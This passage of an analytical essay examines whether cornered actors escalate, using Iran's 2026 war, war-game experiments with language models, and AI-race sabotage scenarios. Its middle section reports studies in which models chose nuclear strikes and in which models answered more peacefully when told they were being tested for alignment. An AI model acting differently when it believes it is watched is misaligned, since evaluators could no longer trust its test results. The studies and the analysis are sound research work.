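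The odds changed as well. In June 2025, closing the strait might have provoked the Americans into trying to overthrow the regime. By March 2026 they were already trying, so the threat of overthrow, which had restrained Saddam in 1991, no longer restrained Iran. Closure still cost Iran oil income, but it might make the war too expensive for the Americans to continue. If survival is worth 100 to the regime and the lost oil sales 15, closure is the better choice whenever it raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points, even for a regime with no taste for risk.

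The two readings differ on what would calm Iran. If Soodavar is right, even limited strikes should make it bolder. If the odds explain its behaviour, a believable promise to leave the regime alone should make it more cautious, whatever it has already lost. The June agreement could have tested this, but it gave Iran little reason to believe such a promise. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Surprise strikes signal Iran is digging in for a long war*, which draws on conversations with Iranian analysts, Tehran never received the $12 billion in foreign assets it expected, and its leaders suspected that Washington was using the pause to rebuild its defences and update its list of targets.

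### Coercion to restore deterrence

Yacoubian sees the escalation as a deliberate attempt to do so much damage that no one would consider attacking Iran again. If that is right, we would expect Iran to choose targets that hurt people with influence in Washington, answer particular strikes in kind, and settle once the terms are good enough. Much of what Iran did fits this account. It accused the United States of hitting a desalination plant and struck one in Bahrain the next day. When its nuclear facility at Natanz came under attack, it tried to hit Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. It also accepted the April ceasefire. By November Trump was citing the wishes of his Gulf allies as a reason not to resume the bombing, though his defeat in the midterms may also have been a reason.

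The strategy damaged Iran's own economic interests. Iran attacked the UAE more than any other country, although the UAE had been its largest source of imports ($20.8 billion in the year to March 2024) and a base for the front companies that helped it evade sanctions. RUSI's *The Real Test for Iran Comes After the War* predicts that the Gulf states will be much less tolerant of that trade in future. A cornered government with no appetite for risk could still have followed this strategy, because a government may reasonably accept such damage if it would otherwise fall. Yacoubian treats the threat to the regime as part of Iran's motive, so her explanation competes only with the strong reading of the cornered actor argument.

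### Plans made before the war

Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) attributes the change to learning. It argues that Iran deliberately held back in 2024 and 2025, studied how its enemies intercepted missiles, and prepared for a longer war in which it would gradually increase their losses. If so, Iran would probably have widened the next war even if the attackers had spared Khamenei and bombed only nuclear sites. The timing gives this explanation some support, because before the war Tehran had signalled that it would not repeat the restraint of June 2025 and had held exercises near the strait.

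Chatham House probably credits Iran with too much foresight, since Iran held back in 2025 partly because it had lost launchers. Iran may simply have learned that its mild response to the American strikes did not stop the United States from attacking again within nine months.

Prepared orders would also explain why Iran could act so quickly after losing its leader. Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) reports Araghchi's explanation of an attack on Oman, which he said had not been the government's choice. He said that military units were now "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. If delegated command explains the escalation, the attacks should look uneven, include mistakes and continue after the government tries to stop them.

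The attack on Oman fits this account, but a foreign minister who wants to keep a friendly neighbour has an obvious motive to blame isolated units. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* objects that disorganized units could not have fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the UAE on the first day. This is a good argument against improvisation but a weak one against delegation, because units can carry out a large, coordinated attack that someone else has planned. In that case, Iran's leaders made the important choice before 28 February, while they were alive and could still negotiate. They would have been acting on a fear of being cornered, rather than gambling after it had happened.

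The change of leader explains less. Iran hit nine countries on the day Ali Khamenei died, and his son Mojtaba said in his first statement that the closure of the strait must "continue". Mojtaba's leadership may explain why Iran kept the strait shut, but not why it widened the war. The killings may also have changed how the government as a whole makes decisions. Responsible Statecraft describes a shadow system that is more confident, less patient and less predictable than the old one. If so, different people are judging the risks, and an observer could easily mistake that for a change in one actor's attitude to risk.

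### Facts that fit the cornered reading badly

On the first day of the war, Ma reported that Iran appeared to be launching fewer missiles and drones than in June 2025. This comparison is now often used to argue that Iran did not lash out, but it holds only for fire at Israel. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* says Iran fired more missiles on the first day of the 2025 war than in the first five days of the new one. That count can hardly include the 247 missiles Iran fired at three Gulf states on 28 February. Iran seems to have redirected its fire more than reduced it, and a government lashing out blindly would be less likely to choose targets that were less well defended and where strikes would do more economic damage.

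Chatham House also finds that Iran's targeting became more selective as the war went on, concentrating on energy sites, ports and supply centres. Reduced capacity may again be part of the reason, since ballistic missile launches fell by 90 per cent within days, according to JINSA. Yet Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that the UAE was still intercepting about ten missiles a day in mid-March, with no clear decline since the third day of the war. This steady rate suggests that commanders were rationing their remaining missiles.

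The closure of the strait was extreme, but it surprised few specialists. Juneau (2026), in *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium*, writes that analysts had long expected Iran to close it in a war that threatened the regime's survival, and to attack the Gulf monarchies if "pushed into a corner". Many war games had produced the same result. On the first day of the war, Admiral Stavridis named the closure as a likely step. These forecasts are some of the better evidence that cornered governments take larger risks, because analysts stated the condition in advance and Iran's behaviour changed when it was met. They also count against the claim that such governments become harder to predict.

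Stavridis's forecast about the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, did less well. He thought Iran might have them attack shipping, but they had still not joined the war in its third week. Iran also has reason to appear unpredictable. According to Ynet, the speaker of its parliament promised in November an "unpredictable" response to any new mistake by the enemy, though Washington could tell from the threat roughly what to expect.

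Iran's behaviour after April is harder to reconcile with desperation. Juneau thought in June that each side believed it had the advantage, and in July Chatham House described a government increasingly confident that it had survived the worst. Yet Iran kept attacking ships, planned tolls, and added control of the strait to the things it would not give up. A government that had closed the strait only because it was about to fall should have been willing to reopen it once that danger eased. Iran may have discovered in March that the closure worked better than expected, and so kept using it. Or its leaders may have believed all along that the Americans still meant to remove them, in which case they would not have thought the danger had eased.

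### What would decide between the explanations

Factors that stayed the same, such as Iran's geography and the regime's founding ideology, can't explain why the strait stayed open in 2025 and closed in 2026. But several possible causes changed together. Besides the threat to the regime, Iran's allied militias had failed to deter an attack, its security forces had just crushed nationwide protests, and its leaders had seen the results of their restraint in 2025. Two wars are too few to separate the effects of these changes. Even if the threat to the regime was the cause, one government's reaction would be little evidence of how often others in its position escalate.

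The most useful document would be the advance instructions that Araghchi mentioned. If Iran's leaders wrote them after June 2025 and ordered attacks on the Gulf in any new war, learning is the better explanation. If the orders applied only when the leadership came under attack, the threat to the regime mattered much more. Messages between Tehran and the missile units on 28 February would show whether anyone confirmed or changed the plan that day.

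Minutes about the strait from both wars would help most with the dispute over risk. The simple calculation of odds would be supported if they showed that officials in June 2025 rejected closure because they feared an American attempt to overthrow them, and that in March 2026 others pointed out that this was already happening. Soodavar's explanation would be stronger if officials expected closure to make the regime's fall more likely and chose it anyway, to avoid accepting their losses. The records should also show what terms officials would have taken in the first week of March, and whether any of them believed that Trump would honour those terms.

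## War games and AI models in simulated crises

Too much changed between Iran's two wars to isolate the effect of the threat to the regime. In a simulated crisis, a researcher can change one factor and hold the rest constant. The same government can face the same rival with or without an exit, with or without a deadline, and while ahead or behind. But the players have nothing real to lose.

### Games with human players

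RAND, an American research organization, runs games about AI crises called "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could match people at most mental work. Each scenario combines an acute crisis for the United States with a sign that far more powerful AI is coming, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues 2025), covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players acted as the president's senior security committee and recommended a response.

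RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Girven writes in the project's newsletter that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Players who recommend an American response can show how American officials might argue about pressing a rival, but not how a trapped rival would react.

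Testing the cornered actor argument with human teams would take many runs. Suppose teams with no exit escalate 80 per cent of the time and teams with an exit 40 per cent. In an experiment with two runs of each version, the chance that both cornered teams escalate and neither of the others does is 0.8² × 0.6², or about 23 per cent. Most such experiments would give an unclear result even though being cornered doubled the rate of escalation.

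### A tournament of nuclear crises

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play through a simulated crisis far more often than busy officials can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

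The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw only verbal descriptions, but the program gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A side won outright if its lead became large enough, and otherwise the side ahead at the end won. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes moved an action at nuclear levels up by one to three rungs.

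Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it counts every action above a certain score, including two kinds of threat against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

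No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent step down only about a quarter of the time. These results aren't strong support for leaving a rival an exit, because the game didn't include one. It had no negotiated settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting on, and a concession mostly gave away territory. The models may have refused to concede because the rules gave them no reason to.

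### What happened at the deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. It crossed the line for tactical nuclear use in only one of its six appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. With a deadline, it crossed that line in all eight of its games and won six.

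In one deadline game about mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

The tournament's best-known result, that a deadline can turn a cautious player into a reckless one, describes only one of the three models. The other two hardly changed. Claude's average action scored 187 in open-ended games and 198 in games with deadlines, and Gemini's scored 183 and 180. Claude lost four of its six deadline games without ever choosing all-out nuclear war.

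The deadline also may not have caused GPT-5.2's change. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of. The open-ended games concerned alliances and a shift in power between the two states. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the model was told that its state or regime was about to be destroyed, and in one of those, that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that then used nuclear weapons may only have been following the briefing. Payne mentions early rounds of that scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back despite the same warning. That comparison would help isolate the deadline's effect, but he gives no numbers for it.

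The mining game is more informative because nobody's survival was at stake. The whole concession went to whoever held more territory after turn 15, so losing narrowly was as bad as losing heavily, as it is for the leader in the earlier model who needs a result of 50 to stay in office. The opponent also had no chance to retaliate after that turn. Even a player with no taste for risk would escalate if they were behind on the last turn. The result fits the weak reading of the cornered actor argument well but provides almost no evidence about the strong one.

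Payne's design could also test the claim that cornered actors are harder to predict, because he recorded every forecast before the move. Some forecasts were badly wrong. In a scenario about regime survival, GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced, and Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack on turn 19. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out war. In another game, Claude was far ahead with about a turn left and lost to a sudden nuclear threat. These examples suggest that past restraint is a poor guide to behavior when the game is about to end. But Payne reports average forecast errors only by model, so his figures don't show whether losing players were harder to predict than others.

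### Losing, level and ahead

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The previous nine rounds were fixed, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the model's country held 10 per cent of the resource and its opponent held 55 per cent. In another, each held 30 per cent. In the third, the model's country held 55 per cent and its opponent held 10 per cent. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs in English that ended in a nuclear launch.

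| Model | Losing | Level | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average launch rate across the nine models rises from 64 per cent when the country is ahead to 88 per cent when it is losing. Nearly all of the rise comes from Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro. Three models launched every time, so losing could not have raised their rate. Haiku launched most often when the sides were level.

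Opus behaved almost exactly as the cornered actor argument predicts, but it wasn't gambling, because Touchent designed the game so that launching always won and carried no risk. The models that held back had some reason other than risk, and in their written reasoning they often called a launch unnecessary or immoral. Losing seems to have overridden that reluctance in Opus. The result is evidence about the argument's claim that cornered actors take extreme action, but not about its claim that they take greater risks.

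GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when it was well ahead, whereas it had played cautiously in Payne's open-ended games. Touchent's instructions said that the models' leaders expected them to win, and the decision came in the final round against a defenceless enemy. The contrast suggests that a model's apparent caution or aggression depends largely on whether the rules let anyone punish it.

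A larger study found a much weaker effect. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios. They added two sentences to some of them, the first saying that the state's survival was in danger and the second raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. When that strike was strategic (large-scale), the added sentences increased how often models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the mention of a strike may account for part of these increases.

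Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. These scenarios had no score to win and no final turn, and the models could choose not to escalate, so they are a better guide than Payne's tournament to what a model would recommend to an official who simply described a crisis. The questions were still multiple choice, however.

None of these experiments varied the exit available to the models. Jensen and colleagues came closest by repeating some questions with an extra option, "None of the above", and asking the models what they would do instead. In escalation scenarios, the models chose that option in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, their proposals usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A proper test would add a settlement of known value to half the games and vary whether the other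 side could break it. If models escalated as often with a reliable settlement worth more than fighting as without one, being cornered could not explain their behaviour.

### Wording and the knowledge of being tested

Small changes in wording can affect a model's decision as much as whether it is winning or losing. Opus launched in 43 per cent of runs, instead of 90, when Touchent gave it the losing version in Japanese. Sonnet, when ahead, launched in 40 per cent of runs in English, but in 93 per cent when the instructions also required it to write out its analysis in English. Even when the question was identical, models in the study by Jensen and colleagues gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of escalation cases. A single run is therefore very weak evidence of how a model behaves in a crisis.

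Models also answer differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The overall average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence to tell the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's own average fell.

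If models recognize that a simulated crisis is a safety test, they may act more peacefully than they would in real use. But presenting the crisis as a game can also make them act more aggressively. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates don't show which bias is larger.

### Learning the part from books

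Language models learn from human writing, including Cold War strategy and, no doubt, many articles about cornered leaders. A model that escalates when told it is losing may be reproducing what writers say such leaders do. If so, treating its choice as new evidence for the argument would count those writers' opinions twice.

Payne's transcripts give some reason to worry about this. He reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted, and he treats this as support for theories of preventive war. But the briefings already specified which state was declining. In one game Claude justified an attack by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude also used the cornered actor story before GPT-5.2's sudden nuclear threat, writing that "desperation may override those constraints",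 though it still predicted a milder move.

Payne replies that the Cold War setting didn't determine the three models' choices, because they behaved very differently under the same briefings. That fairly answers the charge that they were all following one script, but each may have learned a different script, or they may have given the same one different weight. Researchers could test this by giving the models a contest with the same rules and odds but no states, weapons or leaders. If the models escalated just as much when behind, the payoffs would explain their behavior better than a learned script would.

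### Models compared with people

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and language models. According to Jensen and colleagues, the game had no nuclear options, and the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Payne adds that the models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. That would be a serious weakness in advice about a cornered rival, because the adviser has to tell a desperate opponent from a comfortable one. These were old models, and newer ones may do better.

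The more recent experiments are less useful for this comparison because Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not test human players in the same crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves with those of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015, but those governments faced different crises, with different options and real consequences. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But fear might also drive a trapped leader to strike first, so its absence could lead a simulation to overstate or understate the risk of escalation.

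### Advice for someone who feels trapped

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model can influence a decision without making it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a staff officer who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If that officer believes his side is losing and time is short, he will probably say so in his prompt. GPT-5.2 and Opus became most aggressive under those conditions. The model has no independent information about the front, so its analysis may repeat his own pessimism, and he may mistake it for a second opinion.

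Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over AI models escalating crises is overdone and that calls to restrict such systems in national security work are premature. They used a small model with little safety training to repeat part of a 2024 experiment in which models ran eight invented countries for 14 days. Prompting the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

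Their result shows that users can easily push at least one model towards restraint. But their simulation started from a neutral situation, so it didn't test whether the instruction would work when a country faced imminent defeat. They also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Someone also has to write the instruction, and a minister who has decided that every peaceful option leads to ruin is unlikely to ask for more of them. An organization that wanted this protection would therefore have to build it in before the crisis. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether models' tendencies affect the decisions of the people who consult them.

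## Whether falling behind in AI would corner a state

The language models in those experiments advised countries that were losing territory or resources. Some strategists think falling behind in AI could itself corner a real government. They have in mind artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly all mental work. Its first owner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival and keep doing so.

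The argument has six steps: (1) ASI would give its first owner a decisive advantage; (2) the government that is behind believes this; (3) it expects the rival that is ahead to use the advantage against it; (4) it can't catch up in time; (5) it has some way of attacking or sabotaging the rival's project that might work; and (6) it therefore takes the risk. If any of the first four steps fails, the government isn't cornered. If only the fifth fails, it is cornered but has nothing to gamble on, much like Germany's government in the autumn of 1918.

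### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper. They thought that no great power would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A state that was falling behind would threaten to sabotage the leader's AI project, and do so if necessary. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their theory, the leading state holds back because it knows a cornered rival would otherwise sabotage its project.

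The analogy with nuclear weapons is loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that a nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, while a state that practises MAIM stops a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. That state therefore needs no surviving arsenal and can hide its identity. The paper compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

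Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state whose project is sabotaged loses little more than it would by giving the project up, so it may as well try. Suppose that ASI is worth 100 to the leader and the attempt costs 20. If sabotage does no harm beyond ending the project, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of successful sabotage is below 80 per cent.

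Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival has to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on against steadily escalating sabotage. The first argument is more convincing, but it shows only that the threat would slow a determined rival, not that it would deter one.

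### Would the lead be decisive?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions that artificial superintelligence (ASI) must meet to give a state a decisive military advantage. It must increase military power suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual increase. It must also be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities can still resist.

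The case for a sudden leap rests on what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Suppose one country is six months ahead. It is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if capabilities double once a year, but by a factor of 64 if they double every month. A lead that looks modest today could therefore become enormous while staying six months long. This also answers the objection Wildeford and Delaney raised in 2025, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that China was only about six months behind the United States. It is uncertain whether research would speed up that much, since factories and armed forces still have to put new ideas into use.

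The second condition is harder to meet. An ASI might help its owner find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Yet Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks even an early ASI would struggle to disable a whole arsenal. Governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack by tiny drones that jammed most missile launchers might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Fearon has argued that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. His essay appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose contributors disagree about whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all.

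A government can be frightened without being certain that falling behind in AI would make its deterrent stop working. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that, it may put its forces on hair-trigger alert in the next crisis. But a 10 per cent chance of a terrible outcome is a poor reason to start a war that could bring about the same outcome at once.

### What the weaker government would have to believe

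Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they may notice the danger too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect China to see it sooner, because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and Chinese analysts can read the same arguments that American analysts do. However, a state can know how good a rival's AI is without knowing what it will make possible.

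The timing also has to be right, because the weaker state won't see the lead opening up before it is decisive if progress is very fast, and the lead may never become decisive if progress is slow. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would leave enough time to notice and respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that recursive AI self-improvement could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

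The next belief concerns the leading state's intentions. The weaker state faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, because a country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking a promise. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American promises to use AI peacefully would not reassure Russia. Some Americans have given further reason for doubt. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and a lasting version of 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Many Americans remember that year as a triumph, but Russian and Chinese leaders regard it as a disaster to avoid repeating.

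A dominant United States might still leave China alone. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the United States win a confrontation, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while losing almost nothing. If overthrowing the Chinese government disrupted trade, diverted resources from rapid growth at home and put even one American city at risk, American leaders might not think it worthwhile. But Chinese leaders would have to stake their survival on every American president reaching that conclusion.

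### Can the state behind catch up?

China seems to have some hope of catching up in AI. Late in the summer of 2026, press reports citing the research group Epoch AI still put the American lead in the best models at a matter of months. China can also copy models it can't develop itself, because a trained model is a file. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that reached the Trump White House and took a similar view of American data centres.

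A stolen model helps less if the thief has too few chips to run it. An intelligence recursion might need millions of copies of a model working at once, in which case China's shortage of computing power could keep it behind even if it had the same software.

Being first to AGI may also matter less than talk of a "race" suggests. RAND (2026) describes five related contests, including the development of AGI, its military use and its adoption across the economy, and argues that a country's net gain from AI depends on how much it loses to accidents and misuse. A country that came second to AGI could still do better than the winner over the following decade. That possibility would offer little reassurance if the first country to develop AGI could prevent others from competing in the remaining contests.

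Katzke and Futerman think a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they might win. China probably believes it might win now, and a government that thinks it can win has good reason to keep competing rather than attack.

Russia fits the argument better. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In Fearon's model, a state that has already fallen behind has no motive to attack. Russia is already far behind in AI, but not in nuclear weapons. If Russian leaders came to believe that American AI would soon neutralize those weapons, they would be about to lose the one strong position they still held, and the model predicts war in that situation.

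### Sabotage, bombing and Taiwan

A state that decided to act would have a range of options, only some of them desperate. Delaney lists them roughly in order of severity: cyberattacks on data centres, covert physical sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

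Secure governments carry out cyber sabotage too. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and neither country was cornered. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI company would therefore be weak evidence of desperation. Campaigns to influence public opinion are even weaker evidence. FDD (2026) describes an OpenAI report on covert networks, working on Beijing's behalf, that tried to manipulate American debate about AI and technology policy. Stirring up opposition to data centres might slow American AI a little, but it involves almost no expense or risk.

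Cyberattacks can still escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to guess whether an attack on a data centre would count as damaging enough.

Bombing is more dangerous, though in some ways simpler. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* explains that data centres are costly to hide and that an attacker can disable a large one by hitting its cooling systems, transformers or generators. Iran's drone attacks in the Gulf in 2026 showed this on a small scale. The United States has agreed to plans for very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An attacker might expect a milder response to a strike there than to one in Texas, so moving AI projects abroad could make an attacker more likely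 to consider a first strike.

How much a state would gain from bombing data centres depends on how far behind it is. A company can rebuild a data centre, spread its work over many sites or move underground, though all this takes time. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. China, a few months behind, could use that time to catch up. Russia couldn't, and would have to attack repeatedly. A delay would therefore most help a state that is close behind, which also has the least reason to feel cornered.

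The weaker state also has to decide when to act. If the leading state adds computing power a little at a time, no single step may justify a war, as with the small concessions in Fearon's later model. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating a fully automated recursion as the line a state must not cross. They add that vague lines can also deter, since no rival has tested exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear reply. That may be true, but a research programme that has harmed no one is harder to treat as an attack than a strike on a power grid, which a country already has and plainly wants to keep.

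Taiwan is another possible target. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. China could therefore try to stop American AI by attacking Taiwan instead of the United States. A war over Taiwan could also start for other reasons and then spread. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once China and the United States were already fighting. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI, so if China attacked, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether fear of American AI had been decisive.

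### How likely is an attack?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of political variables that raise or lower the risk of preventive war. They applied it to AGI in three scenarios and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. The newsletter Import AI concluded from a later version of the paper that the danger grows if leaders believe in powerful AI, so people who teach governments to take the technology seriously may also be making an attack more likely.

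The risk might be low under Fearon's inequality, because a war between nuclear powers would nearly always do too much damage to be worthwhile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a government just as much.

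Katzke and Futerman take the danger more seriously because they grant the assumptions of those who want America to race. If ASI would be decisive, and governments are rational and well informed, then an American project threatens China's survival and China has reason to stop it. A limited attack might seem less dangerous than waiting, since neither side would want the fighting to become nuclear. This is a good argument against anyone who says both that ASI will bring dominance and that racing for it is safe. It isn't independent evidence that ASI will be decisive, and Katzke and Futerman don't claim that it is.

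Delaney is unusual in giving numbers. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

That figure is the chance that sabotage works as a restraint. The chance that China acts effectively is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, counting a successful cyberattack as effective action. The difference, about 17 per cent, is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't back down, the outcome most likely to end in a major war. All these figures are personal judgments. Raising each of the three estimates by 15 percentage points brings the final result to 48 per cent, and lowering each by 15 brings it to 11.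 Delaney notes that the estimates also depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

### An American attack on China

The country that is ahead today could also be the one that attacks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. According to press accounts, Stokes writes that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres behind the Chinese system. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that doesn't represent the organization's official views, describes the proposal as widely criticized. Some of the blunter remarks in the coverage may come from an online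 event rather than the report, and listing strikes as an emergency option is weaker than recommending them.

The scenario is still useful because it reverses the usual roles. The United States would be a strong country about to lose its lead, like the declining state in Fearon's model. That may also be why Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state that already has AGI can attack from a position of strength, and it knows what it would lose. But the United States would hardly be cornered, because it would keep its territory, government and nuclear weapons unless Chinese AGI could disarm it.

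### Racing without safeguards

A government that is behind can gamble without attacking anyone, by cutting back on safety to build ASI sooner and risking the loss of control over it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, and compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, losing it is worth 10, and losing control of the AI is worth 0. A careful programme gives the weaker state a 10 per cent chance of winning, so it is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. A reckless programme carries a 20 per cent risk of losing control, but if the state keeps control, its chance of winning rises to 40 per cent. That programme is worth 0.8 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10) = 36.8, so a risk-neutral government would choose it. If losing the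 race were worth 60, the careful programme would be worth 64 and the reckless one 60.8, so the same government would choose the careful programme.

The state in the lead is less tempted to be reckless. If care gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning and recklessness 95 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, care is worth 82 and recklessness 76.4. This is the weak reading of the cornered actor argument, and it applies more easily to cutting back on safety than to an attack, because cutting back crosses no border, provokes no immediate retaliation and can happen in secret. Officials may not see it as a gamble, since they can persuade themselves that the danger is small.

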